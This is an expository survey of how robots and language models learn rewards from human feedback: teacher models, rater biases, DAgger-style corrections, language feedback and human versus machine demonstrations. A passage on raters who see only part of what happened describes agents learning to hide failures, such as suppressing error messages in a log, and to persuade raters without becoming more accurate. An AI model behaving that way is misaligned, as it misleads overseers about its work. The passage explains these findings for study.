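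The measured β also helped with some people whose mistakes were systematic, including those who overvalued immediate rewards. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because the β that best described an optimist changed from one reward to another. Even where the measured β helped, a robot given the exact bias often did much better.

#### Which feedback to ask for

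People's reliability also affects which kind of feedback is most useful. A few demonstrations from Larian and colleagues' ideal teacher conveyed more than the same number of comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues found the same for reliable people, but comparisons conveyed more when people were unreliable, even when they were equally unreliable at both tasks. A demonstrator chooses among all possible behaviours, and an erratic one will often choose something uninformative. With a comparison, the robot can make sure that both options are informative.

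In a small study, seven people taught a simulated robot through easy comparisons and through demonstrations that the researchers made difficult with slippery controls. Measuring β separately for each kind of feedback improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people already answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose which kind to request. With a fixed β of 1, the robot would overestimate how reliable the demonstrations were and request them too often.

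Calibrating β may be difficult outside the laboratory because the person has to pursue a goal that the robot has chosen. Ghosal and colleagues do not resolve how to measure β without assigning the person a goal.

### How accurate does the teacher model have to be?

β is only one number in the teacher model, and the formula around it can be wrong too. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a slightly wrong model can lead to a very wrong reward. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average value of

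log(true probability of the person's choice / probability according to the model)

which is zero if the model is perfect.

In the worst case, a tiny error in a robot's model of a person can lead to a large error in what it learns about their goals. Hong and colleagues prove that when actions lie on a continuous scale, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the model and still lead to a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible one. In a version of their example, a person turns a dial that runs from 0 to 1. The robot sees them choose 1 and infers that they want a high setting. They actually want a low one, but greatly overestimate the value of settings extremely close to 1. The robot's model doesn't account for this mistake, so its inference is wrong even though the model accurately predicts the person's behaviour across almost all of the dial.

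The theorem needs a person whose quirks coincide exactly with the observed actions, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely. Under a further assumption, they prove a more reassuring result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average model error

The assumption is that the probability of each action has a single peak as a function of the reward's parameters. The number c measures how sharply the logarithm of this probability curves. If c is 0.5 and the model error is 0.01, the squared error in the reward is at most 0.04, so the reward is typically off by no more than 0.2.

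With plenty of data, the bound is easy to derive. The robot chooses the parameters that fit the data best according to its model. The true parameters fit worse than these by at most the model error. Because of the single peak, if the true parameters are a distance x from the best fit, they fit worse by at least cx²/2. So cx²/2 can't exceed the model error, which gives the bound.

The assumption can fail even in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Someone who goes up could have a parameter in either range, so there is no single peak. The theorem also assumes that correct data and a correct model would identify the reward uniquely, which is often false in inverse reinforcement learning.

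Hong and colleagues tested how errors in a learner's model of a person affect the reward it infers, using flights by ten people in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that expected skilled landings would infer the wrong position. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten people, then gradually changed the learner's model from a near-perfect pilot to this policy. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved, and small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

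Milli and Dragan's small example is consistent with this, even though the model that predicted people better was worse at inferring their goals. A better model lowers the upper limit on the error, but the actual error can still increase as long as it stays under that limit. The experiment also used a single imitation policy in place of ten different people, so it doesn't show what happens when one model has to fit all ten.

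#### Which errors do no harm

Some errors, however large, leave the learner's conclusions correct. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) defines an error as tolerable if the learner, given unlimited data, still infers a reward equivalent to the true one. Two rewards could count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

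They prove that, for a model that works when it is correct, an error is tolerable exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for some equivalent reward. A wrong β meets this condition because someone with β = 2 behaves like someone with β = 1 whose rewards are all twice as large, and doubling every reward doesn't change how policies rank.

Skalse and Abate's result did not prevent a wrong β from doing harm in the laptop example because that robot considered only reward differences of 0 and 1. If it had also considered 0.22, it could have assumed a β of 10 and still explained the person's choices, since 10 × 0.22 = 2.2. The result therefore offers little protection to a robot that has fixed the size of the rewards in advance or has only a few choices to learn from.

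A wrong discount factor is less tolerable. Suppose a person can have a prize worth 1 now or a prize worth 3 in two steps. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later prize is worth only 0.75 to them now, so they take the first. With a factor of 0.9, the later prize would be worth 3 × 0.81 = 2.43, so a robot that assumes this factor can explain the person's choice only by concluding that the later prize is worth at most 1.23 before discounting. It will then recommend the wrong prize to patient people.

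Hong and colleagues give an upper limit on the model error that such impatience can cause, but it is very loose. For these discount factors, five possible actions and rewards of at most 1, the limit is 80. By comparison, a model that assigned a one-in-a-million probability to an action the person always took would have an error of only about 14. The formula guarantees that the error disappears as the two discount factors approach each other, but it can't be used to estimate how large the error is.

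### Can one kind of feedback make up for another?

A robot with several kinds of feedback doesn't depend entirely on one teacher model. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, combine comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. Each kind has its own teacher model, and all of them provide evidence about the same reward:

P(reward | all feedback) ∝ P(reward) × P(comparisons | reward) × P(demonstrations | reward) × P(ratings | reward) × P(stops | reward)

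Neural networks approximate this calculation, so the method also works for tasks that are too large for exact Bayesian inference. Designers don't have to decide how much weight each kind of feedback deserves, because a more reliable kind automatically changes the probabilities more. But if the robot's assumptions about reliability are wrong, the weighting will be wrong too.

Baur and colleagues tested what happens when these assumptions are wrong. They corrupted one kind of simulated feedback at a time while the learner kept its original teacher model. For example, the β behind the demonstrations was 0.1, which makes them almost random, while the learner assumed 10. The table shows how much of its normal performance the learner kept in two grid tasks, one with a cliff and one where rewards are rare:

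| Corrupted feedback | Used alone, cliff | Used alone, rare rewards | Combined with the others, cliff | Combined with the others, rare rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 79% | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| Demonstrations | 19% | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| Ratings | 72% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Stops | 35% | 22% | 100% | 90% |
| All four | – | – | 43% | 50% |

Other feedback almost completely made up for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for bad demonstrations. Corrupting all four kinds of feedback was about as harmful as corrupting demonstrations alone, even though the learner in these tasks had only one demonstration, along with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. The bad demonstration probably did so much damage because a learner with a β of 10 treats every step of a demonstration as strong evidence. This fits Ghosal and colleagues' warning about overestimating β.

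Each figure comes from only ten runs, whose results varied widely. The combined learners also had much more feedback than learners that used one kind. In a separate test without corruption, where the total amount of feedback was the same, a single informative kind often did better in the grids than a mixture. People's errors may also be harder to compensate for than these simulated ones. If someone doesn't notice the laptop, their demonstrations, comparisons and ratings may all ignore it.

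### Mistaken beliefs about how the world works

People can pursue their goals consistently and still do the wrong thing because they misunderstand what their actions will cause. Hong and colleagues mention that people underestimate inertia when they predict how thrown objects will move and overestimate their control over chance events.

They simulated the second mistake in a grid where the agent moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. It could stop at a nearby place worth 1 or take a longer, more dangerous route past lava to a goal worth 3. An agent that underestimated the risk of slipping headed for the goal even when stopping nearby was better.

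A person who misjudges risks looks irrational to a robot that assumes they know the true risks. Suppose a goal is worth 2 and the route to it succeeds 40% of the time, but the person believes it succeeds 80% of the time. They expect 1.6 from the goal and only 1 from a nearby alternative, so they set off for the goal. The robot calculates that the route is worth only 0.8 and can explain this choice in two ways. It can treat the choice as a mistake and lower β, its estimate of how rational the person is, which would also make it give less weight to the person's other choices. Or it can conclude that the goal is worth more than 2.5, since 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.

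The second conclusion could be dangerous. On another route with a 45% chance of success, the robot would expect a reward of at least 0.45 × 2.5 = 1.125 from heading for the goal, so it would go past the lava. The true expected reward is only 0.9, so it should stop at the nearby place instead.

A third explanation is that the person is wrong about the risk. The robot can't tell from the choice alone whether they misjudge the risk or value the goal more, but it can learn this from choices with known rewards. If the person takes the same kind of route to a goal that everyone knows is worth 1.5, they must believe it succeeds more than two thirds of the time. The robot can use this estimate to interpret their other choices. Reddy, Dragan and Levine developed a method in 2018 that learns people's beliefs about how their actions work, and Hong and colleagues report that this makes the inferred reward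 more accurate.

Learning biases without such clues is harder. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn general biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. They also cite Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), who found, surprisingly, that a robot that knows which bias a person has can sometimes learn more from them than from someone who acts perfectly.

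### People who rate language models

Developers of language models face all of these problems at once, because their raters judge long answers on many subjects, often with limited time and knowledge. The usual teacher model is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For answers A and B to the same prompt, it gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

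where r is the reward. This is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options and β = 1. In an example from a public dataset, a rater asked who South Africa's president was and preferred the answer "Cyril Ramaphosa" to "Jacob Zuma". If the rewards differ by 1, the model predicts that raters choose the better answer 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Developers train a reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, and then train the language model to earn a high reward.

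The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer doesn't change the probabilities. Comparisons therefore show which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good.

The formula also treats disagreement between raters as inconsistency. Suppose 70% of raters always prefer short answers and 30% always prefer long ones. The fitted reward will be ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher for short answers, as if every rater slightly preferred them and sometimes made mistakes. A language model trained on this reward will favour short answers for everyone.

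#### Summed reward or regret?

Knox and colleagues found evidence that people compare behaviours with many steps by regret, meaning how far each behaviour falls short of the best that was possible. Researchers usually assume that people compare the total reward of all the steps.

For example, a robot might lose 1 point for every step until it delivers a cup. One video shows it taking two steps towards the table, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each video half the time. But in the second video the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to return, so its regret is 4, compared with zero in the first. Using regret in the formula instead predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first video, which seems far more realistic.

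A learner that expects people to add up rewards will misread this preference. It has to find rewards that make the first video worth 4 more than the second. It could give +1 for each step towards the table and −1 for each step away, or +2 and 0. Both options fit these comparisons equally well. With +2 and 0, however, the robot could earn unlimited reward by walking back and forth, much like the virtual dog that earned praise by walking in circles.

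The distinction matters less when people compare complete answers to one prompt. Each answer then counts as a single action, and its regret is the reward of the best possible answer minus its own reward. The best possible reward is the same for both answers, so it cancels out when they are compared, and the two models make identical predictions. The predictions can differ when raters judge parts of a long task, such as an AI agent's work on a piece of software.

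#### When raters can't see everything

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that raters respond to what actually happened. Suppose an agent installs software and the rater sees only its log. In the past, 90% of clean logs came from successful installations, so the rater values a clean log at 0.9 and a log with an error message at 0. An agent that fails therefore gets 0 if it reports the error and 0.9 if it suppresses the message. More ratings like these would only make the learner more certain that clean logs are good.

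Lang and colleagues showed in 2024 that if raters see only part of what happened, training on their judgements can produce systems that hide failures or waste effort on making their work look good. In such cases the learner may have information about its errors that the human teacher lacks, which is the reverse of the situation in the *RAIL* experiments.

Raters can also miss errors in an answer they see in full. A model can win their approval by making fewer errors or by making its errors harder to spot, and the Bradley–Terry formula rewards both equally. Wen and colleagues (2025) found that training on human feedback can make language models better at convincing raters that their answers are right without making the answers more accurate.

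Liu and colleagues describe a common safeguard against exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Developers train the language model to maximise

learned reward − τ × (divergence from the original model)

where the divergence measures how much the probabilities of its answers have changed, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. A higher τ leaves less room to exploit raters' mistakes, but also less room to learn from their correct judgements. The penalty depends only on how far the model has moved, so it treats a more accurate answer and a more persuasive wrong one alike.

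## Which form of interaction gets the most from a human teacher?

A coach often can't perform a skill as well as the athlete but can still give useful feedback. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, use this example to show that people can help a learner in ways that suit their own abilities. Forms of guidance differ in how much they tell the learner and how much effort they cost the person. They also differ in who chooses the situations that the person responds to:

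| Form of interaction | Who chooses the situations | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The person, by acting | Performs the whole task |
| Labelling | The learner, by acting | Names the right action for every step the learner takes |
| Intervention | The learner, until the person takes over | Watches, and acts when something goes wrong |
| Question | The learner, by asking | Answers |
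| Language | The person | Describes, instructs or comments |

### Why copying drifts

A robot that learns by copying a skilled driver has examples only from the situations that driver gets into. If it steers slightly too far left, it reaches a position the driver was never in, and it has no example of how to get back. This makes another mistake more likely, which takes it even further from the situations in its examples.

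Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses a wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations that the teacher encounters. For behaviour cloning, which simply copies the teacher's actions,

learner's expected cost ≤ teacher's expected cost + T²ε

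T appears twice because a longer task has more steps at which the first mistake can happen and more steps after it that can go wrong. Suppose the learner has a 0.1% chance of making its first mistake at each step and gets everything wrong afterwards. On average, it will get about 5 steps wrong in a task of 100 steps and about 19 in a task of 200. The formula allows for up to 10 and 40, because mistakes may cluster near the start, where they do the most harm. Some problems do show this quadratic growth, although many learners will recover from some of their mistakes.

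More demonstrations don't necessarily help. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart in a racing game, on a track floating in space. Training a learner to copy more of these laps did not make it fall off less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake.

Their solution, Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), has the teacher respond to the learner's own situations:

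1. The teacher performs the task and the learner copies the teacher's actions.
2. The learner performs the task, and the teacher names the right action for every situation it gets into.
3. The learner adds these labels to all its earlier data and trains again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the designer keeps the policy that does best in tests.

With one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after 15.

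If the learner chooses a wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations it gets into itself, the limit becomes

learner's expected cost ≤ teacher's expected cost + u × T × ε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With enough rounds, DAgger achieves a limit of this form, plus a constant that doesn't grow with T. For a task of 200 steps with ε = 0.001 and u = 3, the extra cost is at most 0.6, compared with 40 for behaviour cloning.

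This advantage depends on the teacher being able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If a robot drops a cup of coffee at the first step, even a perfect teacher can't complete the task. Then u can be as large as T, which makes the two limits the same.

The two values of ε also measure error in different situations. Behaviour cloning's ε covers the situations a skilled teacher reaches, while DAgger's covers those the learner reaches, including the ones its mistakes lead to. DAgger's ε may be larger if the learner's situations are harder to learn or if the teacher labels them badly.

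### Labelling while the robot drives

Labelling someone else's driving is hard. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* that people control a machine well only when they can feel how it responds. If the learner has full control of a car, the person's steering has no effect, so they can't tell whether they have turned the wheel too far.

DAgger can also carry out the person's action with some probability at each step, and the learner's action otherwise. The car then responds to the person only some of the time, which feels like a delay in the controls. Pilots who notice that they have less control tend to overcorrect, and a learner that copied these overcorrections would learn something the person never does in normal driving. Giving the person control more often reduces this problem, but if the person always has control, DAgger is the same as behaviour cloning.

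In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested labelling with ten students who knew about robotics but not about these algorithms. The students taught a robot arm to push one object at least 10 cm away from three others. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then taught one version of the robot with 40 more demonstrations and another by labelling 40 of its own attempts, in two rounds of 20. To label an attempt, they watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to show how the arm should have moved.

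With these teachers, the robots that learned only from demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time. Those that also learned from labels, using DAgger, succeeded about 40% of the time, even though DAgger has the better theoretical guarantee.

Part of the problem was that people's labels didn't match their own driving. Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to drive the robot and then label the same movements. The correlation between their driving and their labels was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for moving the arm in and out, where 1 would be a perfect match. The robot's early mistakes also took it into positions that the demonstrations never reached, and some of these required it to back up or change direction quickly. On test examples, where the arm moved at most 10 mm per step, its predictions of how far to extend or retract the arm were off by 3.4 mm after labelling and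 2.1 mm after demonstrations.

Labelling did not have this disadvantage in simulations where a program was the teacher. On 100 random grids, it worked better than demonstrations for a simple learner that could not represent the teacher's policy, and equally well for a more flexible learner. Replacing labels with random ones 30% of the time slowed the flexible learner about as much with labelling as with demonstrations. If the students' labels caused the disadvantage, the errors in them were probably not just random.

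Laskey and colleagues also prove that DAgger can settle on the wrong policy even with unlimited data and correct labels. In their example, a robot makes three turns and can learn only "always left" or "always right". The best route is to turn left three times, but one time in four the first left turn fails and the robot ends up on the right-hand branch, where it should turn right twice.

Suppose this happens in the only demonstration. The robot has seen one left turn and two right turns, so it adopts "always right". On every later attempt it enters the right-hand branch, and the teacher correctly labels the three turns left, right, right, so right turns always stay in the majority. If the teacher gave more demonstrations instead of labels, left turns would soon outnumber right turns, because three in four demonstrations consist entirely of left turns. DAgger's guarantee still holds here,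 but it is very weak because ε is one third. A learner that could choose a different turn at each junction would not have this problem.

The study with students was a small pilot, and two rounds of labelling may have been too few. The kart, which also learned from a person's labels, improved over many more rounds. But the person only had to choose how far to turn left or right, which may be easier than labelling an arm's movements.

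### Letting the person take over

Kelly and colleagues' human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) combines situations from the learner's own behaviour with full control for the person:

1. The learner acts while the person watches.
2. If the person thinks it is getting into danger, they take over and bring it back to safety.
3. The person returns control to the learner.
4. After each round, the learner adds the actions the person took while in control to its data and trains again.

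The experiments used a two-lane road with a parked car about every 30 metres, both in simulation and with a real car that had to avoid simulated obstacles. All the learners began with the same policy, trained to copy 10,000 of a driver's actions, and then received about 2,000 more actions in each of five rounds.

In the simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than either DAgger or behaviour cloning, and it collided and left the road less often. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the person's share of control had fallen from 85% to 44%. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the labels got worse because the controls felt delayed, but they did not measure this directly.

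Takeovers also show which situations the person considers dangerous. The learner consists of several neural networks, and the disagreement between their outputs is used to measure its uncertainty. HG-DAgger records this uncertainty at every takeover and averages the last quarter of the values to get a threshold that helps predict where the finished policy will drive badly. But the method is unsuitable if the person can't notice danger and react in time.

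#### Corrections in current robots

Interventions also work well with much more complicated robots. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) used HG-DAgger for eight tasks, four of them household jobs for a two-armed robot on wheels. The operator holds a pair of motorised arms that follow the robot's planned movements. Touching a grip lets the operator take control of the whole robot from its current position.

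Each robot started with a policy trained on demonstrations. Ai and colleagues then added either 100 more demonstrations or 100 attempts with corrections, collected in four rounds of 25. The success rates without help were:

| Task | Initial policy | 100 more demonstrations | 100 attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing breakfast bowls | 4% | 76% | 96% |
| Packing books into a box | 12% | 52% | 92% |
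| Hanging up a mug | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Opening a fridge and picking up a radio (simulated) | 40% | 30% | 90% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 26% | 58% | 94% |

The corrections were more useful even though the robots trained only on the parts of each attempt that the operator controlled. In the two simulated tasks, a person decided when to take over, but a program carried out the corrections. The advantage there can't come from a person handling the controls better, so the choice of which situations to correct must matter too.

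Most of the benefit came without retraining between rounds. In the fridge task, 100 corrections of the initial policy raised its success rate to 80%, and spreading them over four rounds raised it to 90%. In the other simulated task, the rates were 89% and 93%.

A learner could also treat a lack of intervention as approval and copy everything the robot did without help. This worked almost as well as HG-DAgger in the fridge task, with a success rate of 88%. In the other simulated task, moving strawberries, it reached only 11%, compared with 93% for HG-DAgger. Ai and colleagues think the robot was learning from its own poor behaviour. An operator may let a clumsy movement pass because it isn't worth interrupting, so the fact that the operator didn't take over is weak evidence that the movement was good.

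#### How much work is it for the operator?

Between the first and last rounds, the time operators spent in control during each attempt fell by 72% on average over the eight tasks. Ai and colleagues also had three operators with different levels of experience each teach the mug task over three rounds. The operators' share of control, counted over all the attempts so far, fell in every case:

| Operator | After one round | After three rounds |
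|---|---|---|
| A | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| B | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| C | 16.4% | 14.7% |

The later figures include the first round, so they understate the improvement. If all the rounds took about the same time, operator A was in control for only about 12.6% of the second and third rounds.

This is encouraging, but three people can't represent operators in general. Some of the fall may also reflect operators becoming more tolerant of the robot's mistakes. An operator who is not in control still has to watch. Ai and colleagues did not measure the time spent watching, so we don't know whether 100 attempts with corrections take less of a person's time than 100 demonstrations.

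Developers also use corrections to improve large pretrained robot models. For the household tasks, Ai and colleagues started from π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They list RECAP, the training method for its successor π\*0.6 (2025), among the reinforcement learning approaches that incorporate human corrections.

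### Letting the learner ask

A teacher must pay constant attention to catch a robot's mistakes. A learner that can estimate its own uncertainty can query the teacher instead, but its queries may be inefficient if it starts with no prior knowledge.

If a rule such as "house" depends on some of six features with two values each, a learner that asks whether particular objects are houses may need from 10 to 64 questions to learn it. If the rule requires all six values, only one of the 64 possible objects is a house, and the learner might not find it until its last question. Once it has seen one house, six more questions are enough, because it can change one feature at a time and ask whether the result is still a house.

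The teacher knows which features are irrelevant and can change them all at once, while the learner can't safely change more than one at a time. After the teacher shows two houses that differ in every irrelevant feature, the learner needs to ask only three questions, one for each remaining feature. The whole lesson then takes five examples, which is the optimal number.

Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) realised in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* that this division of work suits people well. In their earlier experiments, people followed advice about positive examples but had trouble with negative ones, often testing the same feature twice. The learner can work out for itself which features it hasn't tested.

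In the new experiment, ten people gave the two positive examples and then pressed a button marked "Any questions?" until the learner had none left. All ten taught the concept exactly, with lessons of optimal or nearly optimal length. The button also kept people from stopping too early, because they no longer had to judge when the learner had finished. Another group, who could use the button whenever they liked but received no advice about examples, did not teach optimally.

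It helps to let the person decide when the learner asks a question. Cakmak and Thomaz report that people often find a constant stream of questions annoying and get a worse idea of what the learner has learned, which may be because the questions are only about what it doesn't know. In another of their experiments, the learner learned as well from a mix of the person's examples and its own questions as from questions alone, and people preferred the mix.

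A question can be more disruptive when the robot is already moving. Kelly and colleagues warn that an earlier method, in which the learner asks for a demonstration whenever its confidence is low, can switch control back and forth between the teacher and the robot much as DAgger does. Merker and colleagues learn about neglected features by asking questions about two recorded movements, which does not interrupt anyone's driving.

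### What people choose to say

In most of these methods, the designer decides what kind of input the person may give. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, let teachers write whatever they wanted. In their game, a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher, who sent the learner messages after each of ten rounds, could see the shapes' values.

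The 104 pairs of players produced three kinds of feedback:

- **Evaluation**, such as "Not a good move", appeared in 63% of rounds.
- **Description**, such as "I think Yellow is bad", appeared in 34%.
- **Commands**, such as "Top left would have been better", appeared in only 6%.

Teachers used more than one form of interaction in some rounds. They mostly began with descriptions and moved on to evaluation as the learner improved. When learners did badly in the sixth round, teachers went back to describing. Commands may be more common in other tasks, because here it was easier to describe good shapes than to spell out the best path.

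To learn from these messages, a machine has to work out what each one refers to. Sumers and colleagues' method gives every message a sentiment score and then looks for weights that satisfy

sentiment ≈ sum of the weights of the features mentioned or implied

"Good job" refers to everything the robot has just collected. If the robot collected three pink squares and a yellow circle, its estimate for pink squares rises three times as much as its estimate for yellow circles, but the latter still rises, possibly by mistake. "Pink squares are good" changes only the estimate for pink squares.

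Another version of the learner also took into account what people leave unsaid. It treated "pink circles" on its own as praise for pink circles, and assumed that unmentioned features were not worth collecting. With live human teachers, this learner earned an average of 42.8% of the highest possible score, compared with 34.7% without these assumptions. Human learners earned 44.3%, although they could also see their scores.

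People gave evaluations most often, but descriptions were more informative. When Sumers and colleagues trained the better learner on only one kind of message, it scored 58.2% with descriptions, 50.4% with evaluations and 31.7% with commands. Evaluation may still make sense late in a lesson, when the learner needs little new information.

#### Instructions or descriptions?

Whether a command is useful depends on how long the learner will have to manage alone. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, give the example of a guide who helps a tourist pick mushrooms. The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "blue mushrooms are bad". If the tourist will visit H patches of mushrooms, the value of a message per patch is

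[reward in this patch + (H − 1) × average reward in future patches] / H

Suppose an instruction leads to a reward of 2 in this patch but only 0.4 in each future one, where that mushroom may not grow. A description leads to 1.5 now and 1 in each later patch. The instruction is better for a single patch. Over two patches, the description is better, with an average reward of 1.25 per patch compared with 1.2 for the instruction. Over four, the averages are 1.125 and 0.8.

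People seem to understand this. In an experiment, 99 participants chose 2,772 messages from menus for tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. They preferred instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the others.

A learner can therefore use the type of message to judge how widely to apply it. A learner that inferred both the rewards and the teacher's planning horizon H earned an average of 0.94 in future patches, compared with 0.79 for one that took messages literally and 0.83 and 0.91 for two that each assumed a fixed horizon. It also did very slightly better than a learner that knew the true H, which earned 0.93. These messages came from real people, whereas Losey and O'Malley's robot, which also inferred how each person teaches, learned only from simulated people. The menus made the task easier, however, because the learner knew exactly what each message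 meant.

#### Telling or showing?

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) directly compared language with demonstrations, using people as both teachers and learners. In the game, shapes were worth +1 or −1 according to a rule about their colour, form and filling. After each round, the teacher either sent messages or played the same level while the learner watched.

In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, language conveyed the rules better than demonstration, and its advantage grew as the rules became more complex. A teacher could write that filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes were good. A learner who watched a demonstration had to work out the rule from the shapes the teacher collected, and often settled on one that was too simple.

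The second experiment, with 284 pairs, hid the shapes' features from some of the teachers, who could see only where the good and bad objects were. Their messages became much less useful because the teachers had to refer to individual objects, such as the top two on the left. Demonstrations worked as well as before. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) had also found that demonstrations are more robust than explanations when teacher and learner perceive different things.

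Three quarters of the demonstrations achieved the highest possible score, so most people taught by doing the task as well as they could, which requires no knowledge of what the learner sees. Teaching this way doesn't solve every mismatch between teacher and learner, though. These learners could see all the features they needed, but a coffee robot with no feature for distance from the laptop would learn little about that distance from either a demonstration or an instruction.

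Demonstration and language also divided the work differently between teacher and learner. For the more complex rule in the second experiment, teachers found it easy to demonstrate, but learners found it hard to learn from the demonstrations. With language, both found the game easy if the teacher could see the features and hard if not. When the learner is a machine, it may be reasonable to save the person effort by leaving the harder part to the machine, provided it can work out the rule.

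## Do robots learn better from people or from trained policies?

Trained policies can demonstrate tasks to robots, as people do. A policy that has learned a task by trial and error can perform it hundreds of times while a computer records every movement, and another robot can learn from the recordings. Once the policy works, this takes little human effort. Whether a robot learns better from these recordings than from a person's demonstrations of the same task depends on the learner and what it learned beforehand.

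### Human and machine data in 2021

Offline reinforcement learning uses recorded attempts and their rewards to work out which actions lead to success, without trying anything itself. In principle it can learn from bad demonstrations as well as good ones, whereas behaviour cloning copies both. Until 2021, researchers had mostly tested it on data from other machines. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, checked whether it also works on human data. Their study, known as robomimic, used three sources of data for simulated robot arms:

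- **Machine:** attempts by a reinforcement learner at different stages of its training. Most of the saved versions never succeeded, and the last few did so 70 to 80% of the time.
- **One expert:** 200 demonstrations by an experienced operator, who steered the arm with a smartphone.
- **Six people:** 50 demonstrations each from two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators.

The table shows success rates for two kinds of behaviour cloning, one of which remembers recent observations, and for two offline reinforcement learning methods, BCQ and CQL:

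| Task and data | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube, machine | 65% | 71% | 91% | 64% |
| Moving a can, machine | 65% | 69% | 75% | 1% |
| Moving a can, one expert | 95% | 100% | 89% | 38% |
| Moving a can, six people | 86% | 100% | 63% | 22% |
| Putting a nut on a peg, one expert | 79% | 84% | 50% | 5% |
| Putting a nut on a peg, six people | 53% | 78% | 14% | 1% |

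BCQ did better than behavioral cloning on machine data but worse on human data for the can and nut tasks. CQL did poorly almost everywhere, so the reversal is a finding about BCQ. The table doesn't show that people are better teachers, because the machine data contain many failures while the human data are mostly successes.

BCQ had trouble even when the data included failures, which a method that compares good and bad actions needs. Mandlekar and colleagues had one operator move the can correctly 100 times and throw it out of reach 100 times, from the same starting positions. BCQ succeeded 45% of the time with these data, compared with 70% for cloning with memory. The best method, at 75%, was IRIS, which combines memory with estimates of how good each situation is. Mandlekar and colleagues suggest this combination as a direction for offline reinforcement learning. Developers still use the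 six operators' data to test new methods, as in *RoMAN-Flow* (2026).

### Pauses and different routes

Memory helps because people act on more than what the robot can currently observe. Suppose a person holds a cup above a saucer for nine steps to check its position, then lowers it in the tenth. A robot that uses only the current image sees the same picture ten times, paired with "stay" nine times and "lower" once. If it always takes the most common action, it will hold the cup there forever. A robot that remembers the last ten steps can learn to lower the cup after waiting for nine.

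People also solve the same task in different ways. If one person carries the cup 20 cm to the left of a laptop and another carries it 20 cm to the right, a robot trained to minimise average squared error will learn to go straight over the laptop. Newer policies can represent both routes and choose one, but they need enough data to learn each.

The robomimic results fit this explanation. On the nut task, memory raised the success rate of cloning by about five percentage points with one expert's data and by 25 with data from six people. But the six people also differed in skill, so the larger gain may not come only from their different strategies.

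### Reinforcement learners as demonstrators

Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RLDG*, made a more even comparison by using only successful demonstrations from both sources. They trained a specialist policy for each task by reinforcement learning on a real robot arm, then used demonstrations from these policies to fine-tune two general-purpose robot models, OpenVLA and Octo. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on an equal number of demonstrations by expert human operators.

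Success rates were higher with the specialists' data in every task. After training on it, OpenVLA picked up an object and put it in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 16 after human demonstrations. Octo succeeded in four attempts after specialist demonstrations and one after human demonstrations. The difference in the amount of data needed was larger for inserting electronic connectors, which requires sub-millimetre precision. OpenVLA needed 45 specialist demonstrations or 300 human ones to insert a VGA connector every time. It inserted a USB-C connector that was not in the training data in 100% of attempts after 150 specialist demonstrations of other connectors, but in only 90% after 900 human ones.

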